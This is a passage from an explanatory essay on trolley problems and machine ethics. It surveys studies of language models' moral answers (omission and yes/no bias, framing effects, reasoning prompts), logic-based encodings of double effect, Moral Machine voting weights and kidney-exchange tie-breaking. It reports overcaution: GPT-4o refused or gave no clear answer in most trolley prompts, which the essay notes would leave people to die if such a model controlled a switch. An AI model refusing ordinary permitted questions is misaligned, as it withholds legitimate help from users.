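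If people object to the rule, a company could write a better one, but if they object to delegating the decision, no rule will satisfy them and the company would need a human at the switch. The experiment cannot distinguish between these objections, partly because participants had no way to say whether they wanted the robot to stand by or wanted no robot there. About a third of them (34.7%) said that the engineers should not program the robot to divert the train, but a robot without that instruction will let four miners die, and its engineers will have chosen that too.

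After a fatal accident, investigators and journalists would soon ask who had programmed the machine, so the versions that mention engineers are probably the better guide to how the public would react. Even in those versions, more than 60% of participants thought diverting the train was permissible. A company whose robot diverted a train could expect most Americans to accept it, but also more objections than a repairman would face. The experiment is too small to show how many more.

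## Tests of language models on trolley cases

The robots in those experiments were characters in stories, and only people gave verdicts. Researchers can also put a dilemma directly to a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model can answer thousands of versions, each in a separate session so that one answer cannot influence the next. This makes it easy to run every case twice, the second time with the default course reversed, which experimenters have rarely done with people.

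### One deer, two questions

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, that frames dilemmas in two ways, as action and as omission. In one dilemma, your car has hit a deer and left it badly injured on a forest road. Your passenger is a friend who knows how to kill it humanely. In the action frame, he is waiting for your word, and the question is whether you will have him euthanise the deer. In the omission frame, he is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop him.

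Someone who favours euthanasia should answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, and someone who opposes it should do the reverse. A model that answers "no" to both leaves the deer to suffer in one version and lets it die in the other. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and they count "yes" to both as action bias. They then calculate three rates:

- The omission bias rate is the share of pairs with two "no" answers.
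- The action bias rate is the share with two "yes" answers.
- The frame-consistent rate is the share with one of each.

The three rates add up to 100%. If a model answers 200 pairs and gives 60 double noes, 10 double yeses and 130 mixed pairs, its rates are 30%, 5% and 65%.

The dilemmas came from MoralChoice, an older collection, and none has a clearly right option. Lee and colleagues had one language model rewrite each dilemma in two frames, which gave 657 usable pairs. Another model then answered every pair in each of five philosopher personas: a utilitarian, a Kantian, an Aristotelian, a care ethicist and a contractualist. They kept the 218 pairs on which at least two personas consistently favoured opposite outcomes. They then tested eight models without personas, and five more in an appendix. The number after some model names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values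 adjusted during training.

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Frame-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
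| *Appendix:* GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| *Appendix:* DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| *Appendix:* Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| *Appendix:* Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| *Appendix:* GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

In the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the larger model had less omission bias than the smaller one. Lee and colleagues don't treat this as a general law, because models in the same family may also differ in their training. None of the thirteen models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the table is weak evidence about the models people use now.

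Omission bias alone is a poor basis for ranking models because it misses other ways that framing changes their answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash had nearly the lowest rate of omission bias, but the outcome it chose still changed with the framing in 29% of pairs, mostly because it answered "yes" to both versions. Qwen3.5 27B had more than twice as much omission bias, but the outcome it chose changed in only 18% of pairs.

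The worst scores may not reflect any moral preference. A program that ignored the story and answered "no" at random 72% of the time would answer "no" twice in 0.72² ≈ 52% of pairs and "yes" twice in 0.28² ≈ 8%, and it would look consistent in the other 40%. Llama 3.1 8B also answered "no" about 72% of the time, and its corresponding rates were 49%, 5% and 46%, only slightly better than random answering.

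The first eight models had an average omission bias of 30% on the dilemmas that Lee and colleagues selected, about 17% on a random sample from all 657 pairs, and about 12% on the rejected pairs. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement between philosophical personas is a good way to find dilemmas that expose the bias. Cohen and Quinlan's footrace would also predict the difference, since the options in the selected dilemmas are more evenly matched. The 30% is a rate for hard cases, and even the 17% comes from dilemmas chosen for being ambiguous.

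Answering "no" in both frames can also be reasonable. The friend with the deer knows what he is doing, and you might think that you should neither order him to kill an animal nor overrule him once he has decided to. Lee and colleagues kept bosses and commanders out of the omission frames so that a model would not answer "no" out of deference to authority, but they could not rule out deference to a friend.

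### Two meanings of "no"

There is a more basic problem with the pairs. In both frames, "no" is the answer that leaves things alone, so a model that is reluctant to act and a model that simply produces the word "no" too often will get the same score. Separating them takes two more questions, which ask about not acting:

| Question | Friend is waiting for your word | Friend will go ahead unless stopped |
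|---|---|---|
| About acting | Will you have him do it? | Will you stop him? |
| About not acting | Will you keep him waiting? | Will you let him go ahead? |

A model with a pure preference for inaction answers "no" to both questions in the top row and "yes" to both in the bottom row, while a model with a pure bias towards the word "no" answers "no" to all four.

The first study in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the responses of 285 people from a representative American sample with those of four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) on 22 realistic dilemmas. In the 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to permit assisted suicide or report wrongdoing at work, the models endorsed inaction more often than the people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports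 that this happened whether or not acting would break a moral rule. A rule against harmful acts can't explain inaction in the cases where acting breaks no rule.

The other nine dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, for example whether to save water in a drought. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required acting and 99.25% of the time when it didn't. We can analyse this like the invented example of the doctor and the shop assistant. If s is the pull of altruism and a the pull of not acting, then 50 + s − a = 50 and 50 + s + a = 99.25, so both are about 25 points. An experimenter who tested only cases where altruism required no action would have concluded that the models were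 almost always altruistic. The estimates of s and a are rough because a result so close to 100% can't show the full strength of either pull.

The second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The preference for inaction appeared again, and most of the models also leaned towards "no", so their advice flipped with the wording of the question, while people's answers did not. The third study, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. For example, if your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call, a model biased towards "no" will answer "no" both when you ask whether to leave the call and help and when you ask whether to stay on it. According to 404 Media, rewording shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by between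 9.8 and 33.7 points.

In the last study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the two biases. Developers first train a model to continue text from the internet and elsewhere, then fine-tune it, or train it further, to give the kind of answers they want from a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases strongly. The version without fine-tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Centaur is the more informative comparison, because a model without fine-tuning might look unbiased only because it was guessing. The Centaur result suggests that fine-tuning produces these biases only when developers use it to get the behaviour people want from a chatbot, though the evidence comes from one family of models.

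GPT-4o was one of the four models in these studies, yet it had the lowest omission bias of the thirteen that Lee and colleagues tested. The two teams used different dilemmas and scored them differently, and a model's omission bias seems to depend on the test used.

When a model answers "no", it is choosing a verdict, a word, and usually the option printed second, and a bias toward any of these could affect its answer. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied all three independently in twenty dilemmas, with 1.35 million trials on ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. Several of the newest models, by contrast, seemed unbiased when Huang simply reversed the question, but they favored one verdict whatever word or letter stood for it.

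Such an attachment can stay hidden if an opposite bias cancels it out. If a model is biased 20 points towards agreeing with whatever the question proposes and 20 points towards the word "no", reversing the question will reveal neither bias. A benchmark that only reverses the question could therefore wrongly rate the model as unbiased.

### Reasons before and after the answer

Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce omission bias by changing the instructions. They had first told their eight main models to answer only "yes" or "no". The table compares that prompt with four others, with results averaged over the same models.

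| Instructions | Omission bias | Action bias | Frame-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, apply it, then answer | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

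The timing of the answer seems to matter. Both prompts that put reasoning before any answer reduced the bias, and both that began with a tentative answer increased it. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model may first produce a cautious "no" and then reasons for it. Asking models to imagine the reversed case, which a philosopher would probably have recommended, worked worst.

Thinking step by step reduced omission bias by 16 points on average, but consistent answers rose by only 8 points, and action bias rose by the other 8. Llama 3.1 8B was an extreme case. Its omission bias rose from 49% to 90% when it had to state a principle, and to 96% when it had to imagine the reversed default. Those two prompts also changed the format of the final line, which may have caused errors in a model this small.

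Reasoning before answering helped in one dilemma, in which a doctor's colleague is illegally giving vital medicine to poor patients. The doctor must decide whether to report him or, in the other frame, whether to withdraw a report. Without reasoning first, Llama 3.1 70B answered "no" in both frames. When it reasoned first, it weighed the patients' need for the medicine in both frames, then answered "no" to reporting and "yes" to withdrawing the report.

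The models' explanations do not support the idea that appealing to a principle cures the bias. Lee and colleagues examined 517 cases in which a model had originally answered "no" twice and then had to think step by step. The model named an ethical theory or principle in 38% of the 270 cases that became consistent, in 30% of the 174 that stayed the same, and in 44% of the 73 that overshot to a double "yes".

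Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared answers with explanations more directly in *Pull or Not to Pull?*. They gave 14 models 27 trolley cases from a popular online game, many of them absurd. They told the models to act as ethics experts, either with no further guidance or guided by one of nine outlooks. On average, models pulled the lever in 82% of cases when told to be utilitarian, 66% with no further guidance, and 31% when told to be loyal to family.

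The models' explanations contradicted their answers in 8% of cases without guidance and in 14% with deontological guidance. Typically, a model cited a rule against harming the innocent but chose to pull the lever. Ding and colleagues asked for the answer before the explanation. Because a language model writes its text in order, the explanation could not have influenced the answer, even when the two agreed, unless the model had reasoned privately beforehand.

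### Models that discuss the case

Companies increasingly combine several models in one system, and a group may answer differently than its members would alone. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) put two or three copies of the same model into a six-round discussion and had each copy rate how acceptable an act was from 1 to 7. They compared these ratings with those of the same model working alone.

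In dilemmas like the footbridge case, where someone directly harms one person to help others, the groups rated the act more acceptable. Averaged over six models, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. The increase appeared in all six models, although for GPT-4.1 it appeared only in groups of three. In dilemmas like the switch case, where the harm is less direct, discussion made no significant difference.

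Groups of people also become more willing to sacrifice one person for several. An earlier study using the CNI model concluded that this was because people in groups became more sensitive to consequences, without caring less about norms or becoming less reluctant to act. When Keshmirian and colleagues gave language models the CNI questionnaire and other scales, the explanation varied between models. After discussion, some gave less weight to norms, while others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. Some also changed in how readily they favoured acting.

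Two systems could show the same rise in utilitarian choices for different reasons, and then behave differently in other kinds of dilemma. A company that tested one copy of a model but installed three would also not have tested the system it installed.

### Whom the models spare

The Moral Machine's crashes were an obvious test for language models because the results could be compared with the survey's estimates for people. In 2024, *The moral machine experiment on large language models* presented GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 with 50,000 crashes each and GPT-4 with 10,000, and estimated the same nine effects as the original survey. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* later extended the method to many versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and other models.

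The four models from 2024 are now obsolete, but they illustrate a lasting difficulty in measuring the preferences of a model that doesn't always give a clear answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 clearly chose one of the two groups in about 95% of crashes, and PaLM 2 in almost all of them, but Llama 2 did so in only 80%. Suppose a model gives a clear answer in 80% of crashes and spares the doctor in 60% of those. If it had answered every time, it could have spared the doctor in anywhere from 48% to 68% of crashes, so it might not favour doctors at all.

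A few of the cases that Ding and colleagues used are about who the victims are. In one, the trolley is heading for a good citizen, and pulling the lever will kill a criminal instead. Players of the original game had voted millions of times on each case. According to the paper, 82% of players pulled the lever in this one, but 11 of the 15 model versions in its results table did not.

This might mean that the models valued the two people equally, or nearly so, and were slightly reluctant to act. Their other answers fit that reading. All 15 pulled the lever to save five people when doing so killed one, and when it killed four. If a death caused by acting is w times as bad as a death that results from not acting, the second choice requires 4w < 5, so w must be below 1.25. If w is between 1 and 1.25, a model that valued both lives equally would kill four people to save five but would not divert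 the trolley from the good citizen.

But the trolley always headed for the good citizen, so the answers can't show whether the models were sparing criminals, treating both people alike or leaving the lever alone. The paper also used only one answer for each combination of model, case and outlook, and its text does not always agree with its tables. It gives public support for sacrificing yourself as 82% in one place and 38% in another.

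Models saved a best friend instead of strangers in 81% of answers under the family-loyalty outlook, compared with 13% under the fairness outlook, so a model's apparent preference for a friend can depend heavily on one line of instructions. Ding and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found biases when researchers added age, gender and nationality to trolley cases, and inconsistencies when they tested 19 models on Moral Machine scenarios in 112 languages.

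Xu, Zhu and Yan tested how nine models choose between people with different protected attributes, the personal features on which the law forbids discrimination. They ran 50,400 trials with single attributes and combinations, in dilemmas about whom to protect or whom to harm. All nine models favoured some groups over others. Open-source models, whose developers publish them for anyone to run, had stronger preferences for marginalised groups. Visitors to the Moral Machine, by contrast, tended to spare executives rather than homeless people.

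The direction of the preferences also depended on the model and the dilemma. This makes it risky to summarise a model by an exchange rate, such as one life from one group for two from another. A model with a stable ranking would protect the same people it declined to harm. If its ranking changes when the question changes from protecting to harming, no single rate describes it. A company that replaced one model with another could also change whom its system favours without anyone deciding that it should.

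Some people will find a preference for marginalised groups less objectionable than a preference for executives. The models' answers show what a particular training process produced, but neither they nor the public's answers can settle whether those people are right.

### The same dilemma in other words

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) checked the methods of earlier work on the moral judgements of models and found that the way the researchers presented the options had distorted the results. Changing only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", altered the models' answers. Oh and Demberg therefore reject the earlier findings.

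The 2024 Moral Machine study labeled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2". Researchers can cancel a simple preference for the first option by showing half of the crashes in the opposite order, but this does not cancel the effect of the labels if every crash uses the same ones. Collecting 50,000 answers does not help either, because it only measures more precisely how a model responds to one format.

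One claim is that models that reason before answering are more utilitarian. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked GPT-4o and o1-mini 1,000 times each whether to pull the lever in the switch case and whether to push the man in the footbridge case. Only o1-mini was a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. o1-mini said "yes" to pulling the lever 99.2% of the time and to pushing the man 40.1% of the time, compared with 41.5% and 0% for GPT-4o.

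Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with GPT-4o and three other models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and o3. The original prompt named the dilemma without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?", and required a "Yes or No" answer and the number of people who would die. Himmelreich also tried reversing the order to "No or Yes", describing the scenario in full, and asking whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows how often each model approved of the act in 100 attempts per prompt.

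| Case and model | Original | "No or Yes" | Described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Switch, GPT-4o mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Switch, o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Switch, o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
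| Footbridge, o3 | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

In the switch case, the difference between reasoning models and other models disappears once the prompt describes the scenario. GPT-4o said "yes" in 14% of attempts and "no" in 17%, and in the remaining 69% it refused or gave no clear answer. Its low rate of "yes" answers therefore does not show a deontological leaning. Himmelreich attributes the refusals and unclear answers to safety training or filters that react to a request for advice about killing.

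Himmelreich treats his prompts as equivalent, but the last one is not quite equivalent to the others. In 1985 Thomson thought that the bystander may turn the trolley but need not, so she could have answered "yes" to "Is it permissible?" and "no" to "Should I?". GPT-4o mini's 92% for pushing the man may reflect the same distinction, or it may be meaningless, since the model also answered "yes" at the switch when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". This problem does not affect his conclusion about GPT-4o, because the described version presumably still asked "Should I?" and got 100%.

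Reasoning made some difference in the footbridge case. When the prompt described the case, the two reasoning models approved of pushing in 71% and 43% of attempts, while the other two never did. But o3 approved in only 9% of attempts when asked whether pushing was permissible, so a researcher who used only that prompt would have reached nearly the opposite conclusion about o3.

The answers also changed over time. GPT-4o's answers were in favor of pulling the lever 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time on 14 March, although the prompt and model version were the same. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed a safety filter outside the model. If so, even a careful test measures the whole service on a particular day, and the company can change that service without renaming the model.

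These objections apply less to the findings about omission bias than to the findings about social value. Lee and colleagues and Cheung and colleagues built rewording into their tests and measured, among other things, how unstable the answers were under it. Huang's recent results also suggest that researchers can work around the forced-choice format. He let models state their decisions freely, then had a separate model classify them. Two families of classifier agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored, and the results correlated well with ratings on a graded scale (a median correlation of 0.87). This is good evidence that many models have a measurable position on a dilemma, though a forced "yes" or "no" may miss it.

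### From answers to actions

Even a stable answer is no evidence of what a model would do if it had something to lose. Every model in Ding and colleagues' table chose to pull the lever when this meant dying in place of the five, while only 38% of players did. The players were not at risk either, but they could at least imagine wanting to live. A model gives up nothing by writing "yes". Even for people, answers to trolley-style questions did not predict who would press the button in the experiment with the mice.

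The wording of these tests widens the gap. Cheung and colleagues asked models to imitate people or advise them, not to decide for themselves what a machine will do. The answers could still matter a great deal if a hospital relied on a chatbot's advice. Lee and colleagues worry about a model that recommends going ahead with an operation if it is already scheduled but recommends against scheduling the same operation if it isn't. But Maier told Dolan that his team had not studied whether biased advice changes what people do.

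Answering and acting differ most when a model refuses. In a conversation, a refusal is neither "yes" nor "no", and Himmelreich is right that we should not read it as a moral view. But if software built on GPT-4o controlled the switch, and the trolley turned only when the software sent a command, a refusal would leave the five to die, just as a decision not to turn the trolley would. With the original prompt, 14% of GPT-4o's responses were "yes". At that rate, the software would leave the switch untouched in 86% of emergencies, even though all of the model's responses favored turning the trolley when the prompt described the case in full.

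Researchers usually try to prevent refusals. Lee and colleagues told their models not to refuse or hedge, and Ding and colleagues turned off safety filters where they could. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* answered refusals from ChatGPT or Claude Sonnet with a standard follow-up that asked for a choice. This makes sense if the aim is to find out which option a model favours, but these tests may understate how often a model in use would do nothing.

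A direct test would have to score actions. One of Lee and colleagues' dilemmas concerns an old debt to a relative. In one version, the repayment has not yet been arranged. In the other, it will leave your bank account tomorrow morning unless you cancel it. An experimenter could give a model control of a simulated account, with commands for making and cancelling transfers, and check the balance the next day. If the model neither made the payment in the first version nor cancelled it in the second, that would be a double omission, whether it had decided to leave things alone, refused to get involved, or discussed the dilemma but failed to send a command.

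## Turning trolley judgements into rules a machine can follow

A company that doesn't want a machine's choices to depend on a language model's answers could have its programmers write a moral principle into the software as a set of logical conditions. They could also train the software on people's choices, or have it add up the expected harm of each option and give extra weight to harm the machine causes by acting. Whichever method they use, they have to settle details that philosophers and survey respondents left open.

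### A principle written in logic

In *Modelling morality with prospective logic* (2009), Pereira and Saptawijaya modelled six trolley cases as logic programs. Each program starts with the facts of the case and the agent's two options, which are to intervene or to watch the five people die. It treats each option as a hypothesis and works out what would follow. Constraints then eliminate some of these futures, and preferences choose among the rest. A program can follow the doctrine of double effect, for example, by using a constraint that eliminates any future in which the agent kills someone as an intended means, and a preference for the remaining future with the fewest deaths. In the switch case, the constraint eliminates neither option, and the program chooses to divert the trolley because fewer people die. In the footbridge case, the constraint eliminates intervening, so the only remaining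 option is to watch.

Four of the six cases form two matched pairs. In the loop case, a man's body stops the trolley, while in its partner the man stands in front of a heavy object that stops it. In the other pair, one switch drops a man from a footbridge into the trolley's path, and another brings down the whole footbridge with a man on it. The doctrine of double effect forbids the first act in each pair and permits the second, because only the first relies on the man to stop the trolley.

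Pereira and Saptawijaya also programmed Kamm's doctrine of triple effect. It permits an agent to act because a harm will occur, but not in order to bring that harm about. On this view, the agent in the loop case turns the trolley to get it away from the five, and is willing to do so because the man's body will keep it from coming back around to them. But if the loop were empty and the agent had to shove a man onto it, he would be acting in order to have the trolley hit the man. Triple effect therefore permits the turn in the loop case and forbids the shove.

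Writing a program like this forces a programmer to be exact, and running it can show which cases two principles decide differently, but not which principle is right. Pereira and Saptawijaya counted a decision as appropriate if it matched what most people say, and they took people's verdicts from work John Mikhail published in 2007, in which turning the trolley onto the loop was judged impermissible. A program that reproduced that verdict would not match what most respondents said in the later survey of 42 countries.

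Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, used a richer logic that can represent what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. In their version, an act complies with the doctrine if it meets four conditions:

1. The program cannot prove that the act is forbidden.
2. The act's benefits exceed its harms by more than a chosen amount, γ.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect, and the program cannot prove that it intends a bad one.
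4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.

Their informal statement of the doctrine also requires that the agent would rather not face the choice at all. They left this condition for future work because it needs difficult reasoning about counterfactuals.

To test the fourth condition, the software deletes every statement about the things involved in the bad effect, including the victim, and checks whether the rescue still happens. This is close to Thomson's rough test of whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran the switch and footbridge cases with two people in danger instead of five, counting each death as −1 and setting γ at 0.5.

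| Condition | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Not provably forbidden | Met | Met |
| Net benefit above 0.5 | Met (two saved, one killed) | Met (two saved, one killed) |
| Good effect intended, no bad effect provably intended | Met | Met |
| Harm not a means | Met: without the man, the trolley still turns | Not met: without the man, nothing stops the trolley |

Pushing the man meets the third condition because the program derives the agent's intention from its duty to save the two people, and nothing in the program implies that someone who pushes a man under a trolley intends his death. Foot raised this difficulty in her example of the potholers and their dynamite. The formal version still gives the expected verdict, but only because of the fourth condition.

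Under the first and third conditions, missing information also counts in the act's favour. If a programmer forgets to include a prohibition, the program can't prove that the act is forbidden, so the act passes. If nobody has recorded a machine's bad intentions, they can't count against it.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that their method needs access to a machine's intentions. They imagine two automated cars that must each hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs, so its act violates the doctrine, although the two cars behave identically. Kamm's case of a driver who turns the trolley to kill his enemy is an objection to this result. We would want to know about the car that likes killing dogs and take it off the road, but it would be odd to conclude that it should have hit the human.

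The doctrine does not set a value for γ either. With γ at 0.5, a machine would be allowed to kill 99 people as a side effect of saving 100, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's summary requires benefits to outweigh harms "by a significant amount". With γ at 5, the machine would not be allowed to turn the trolley in the ordinary switch case, which saves a net four lives.

In both cases, they applied the conditions only to intervening. If doing nothing had to meet them too, it would fail the second condition, since it spares one person but lets two die. On the footbridge, the agent would then have no permissible option. So the program gives the usual verdicts only if doing nothing needs no justification, which is a large part of what philosophers disagree about.

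Speed is a practical obstacle. The switch case took 39 formulas to describe, and simulating its two options and checking the fourth condition took about 2.2 seconds. In that time, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 30 metres. Faster computers would help, and a company could run some checks before selling the car, but a real street contains far more than a trolley and three people. The 2017 version also could not handle uncertainty. Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016), in *Modeling morality using logic programming*, had already moved from trolley cases to uncertain actions in their own framework. According to Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, researchers have used the richer logic to model several versions of double effect, weakness of will and virtue ethics, but automating its proofs requires new methods.

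### Weights learned from people's choices

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, tried to avoid choosing a principle at all. They used about 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, and built the system as follows:

1. They described each outcome by its features, such as the number of elderly women who would die and whether they were crossing legally.
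2. For each visitor, the software estimated a weight for every feature. Adding up the weighted features gives an outcome a score.
3. They averaged the weights over all visitors.
4. In a crash, the software calculates each outcome's score from the average weights and selects the highest.

The model assumes that people choose somewhat inconsistently. If outcome A scores d points more than outcome B for a visitor, the visitor chooses A with probability Φ(d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%.

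The researchers averaged the 1.3 million models beforehand because a vehicle has no time to poll them in an emergency. They proved that many common voting rules, when applied to the single averaged model, will accept its highest-scoring outcome as a winner. But averaging can change which outcome wins. Suppose A leads B by 1 point for each of two visitors, while B leads A by 2.5 points for a third. The first two would each choose A 84% of the time and the third would do so about 0.6% of the time, so A would get 56% of the votes on average. However, A's average lead is (1 + 1 − 2.5)/3 ≈ −0.17, so the software selects B because the third visitor's large score difference outweighs the smaller differences of the other two.

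This seems to be rare in the Moral Machine data. When Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a simulated vote in 3,000 test cases, the two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little, but this agreement is not evidence that the weights describe the visitors correctly, let alone that the choices are right. Each visitor had made only about 14 choices, too few to determine weights for 23 features. In a test on invented voters with 20 features and 30 choices each, the learned weights picked the right winner 74.6% of the time.

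Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error in individual models to cancel out, which might be true of random mistakes but not of a prejudice that most visitors share. The software reproduces the preference for high-status characters, even though visitors tended to favour equality when they could set a slider for status. A majority could thus decide that a minority matters less, the danger named in the title of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). Noothigattu and colleagues also ask whether gender and profession should affect who lives, and they meant the system only for cases that engineering and the law had failed to settle.

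They also describe a related project with a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom compared up to 100 pairs of options. The resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy, so the method can work much better when the voters know the subject and answer more questions.

The system's features record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many of each of the website's 20 characters would die, but not whether the vehicle stays on course or swerves. Because the website assigned the groups to the two outcomes at random, the choices of a visitor who always kept the vehicle on course would look random in the data. The system therefore gives acting and not acting the same weight, whatever its voters thought about the difference.

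### Kidneys and patient profiles

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with other patients. A computer searches for the set of swaps that gives the most people a transplant. Several sets often tie, and details of the software then determine who gets a kidney. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public judgements to break these ties instead.

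The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online which features of a patient should and should not affect who gets a kidney. Eighty named age as something that should count, 53 named health-related behaviour such as drinking, and 44 named general health. Only 7 named contribution to society and 9 named criminal record, and the researchers dropped both. The low counts don't show that people reject these criteria, because respondents had to think of the features themselves and the instructions had mentioned age as an example.

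The researchers then built eight patient profiles by combining two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). Another 289 people chose between every pair. They chose the young, healthy, light drinker in 94.0% of her comparisons and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in remission in 6.4%. They also preferred a light drinker who had had cancer to a heavy drinker who was otherwise healthy. Judgements about patients' conduct therefore bring social value into the system, although the researchers had dropped contribution to society as a factor.

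Freedman and colleagues turned these choices into weights by giving each profile a score p, so that the probability of choosing patient i over patient j is pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). If the top profile scores 1 and the next scores 0.236, we should expect people to choose the first in 1/1.236 ≈ 81% of comparisons. The scores measure how widely people agree on a ranking, so they do not mean that people think the first patient's life is worth about four times as much as the second's.

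The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It uses the scores only to choose among the sets of swaps that achieve that number, selecting the one with the highest total. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients received a match with or without the scores, but with them, the top profile was matched nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of the difference was among patients with hard-to-match combinations of blood types.

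The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the scores with weights that kept the same order but ranged only from 1 down to 0.993, because even a tiny difference in weight can decide the outcome when weights are used to break ties. The scores imply that 66% of people would choose an otherwise healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks over a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission. If two sets of swaps differ only in which of these patients gets a kidney, the 70-year-old will always get it, and the third of people who disagree will have no influence. A lottery weighted by people's choices would give the younger patient a chance.

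Nobody is killed to provide these kidneys, so the choice resembles Foot's case of the scarce drug more than the switch case. The question is whom to help, not whether to act. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange, where they think doctors, patients, donors and others should have a say. But leaving ties to the software also determines which patients get kidneys, by a method nobody has had to defend.

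### Fine-tuning a language model towards an ethic

Developers can also train a language model on choices that follow from a particular ethical theory. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on artificial examples from economic games. In the best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and the other to balance that payoff against a Kantian concern with what would happen if everyone made the same choice.

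The researchers then gave both versions dilemmas about automated vehicles. Both consistently favoured saving more lives, but their answers differed on which car to buy. The self-interested version was less willing to buy a car that saved the most lives when family members might be inside, while the Kantian version gave the same answer whoever the passengers were. The original GPT-4o's answers consistently put others before itself.

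Notably, training on economic games changed answers about cars. But the models trained on the two ethics agreed on whom a vehicle should save, so a developer could not settle that question by choosing one ethic over the other. The label "Kantian" may also mislead, because Kant's followers object to weighing some people's lives against others', whereas this model learned only to consider what would happen if everyone made the same choice.

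Fine-tuning can also introduce a preference nobody chose, such as the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. A developer who trained a model to follow a particular ethic would still have to test it with the outcomes of acting and not acting swapped.

### A weight for harm by acting

The third method puts an explicit weight on acting. Risk-based planning software for vehicles scores each possible manoeuvre based on the harm it might do, and selects the one with the lowest score. A programmer who accepts the act-omission asymmetry can apply a multiplier, k, to the harm that the vehicle would cause by acting.

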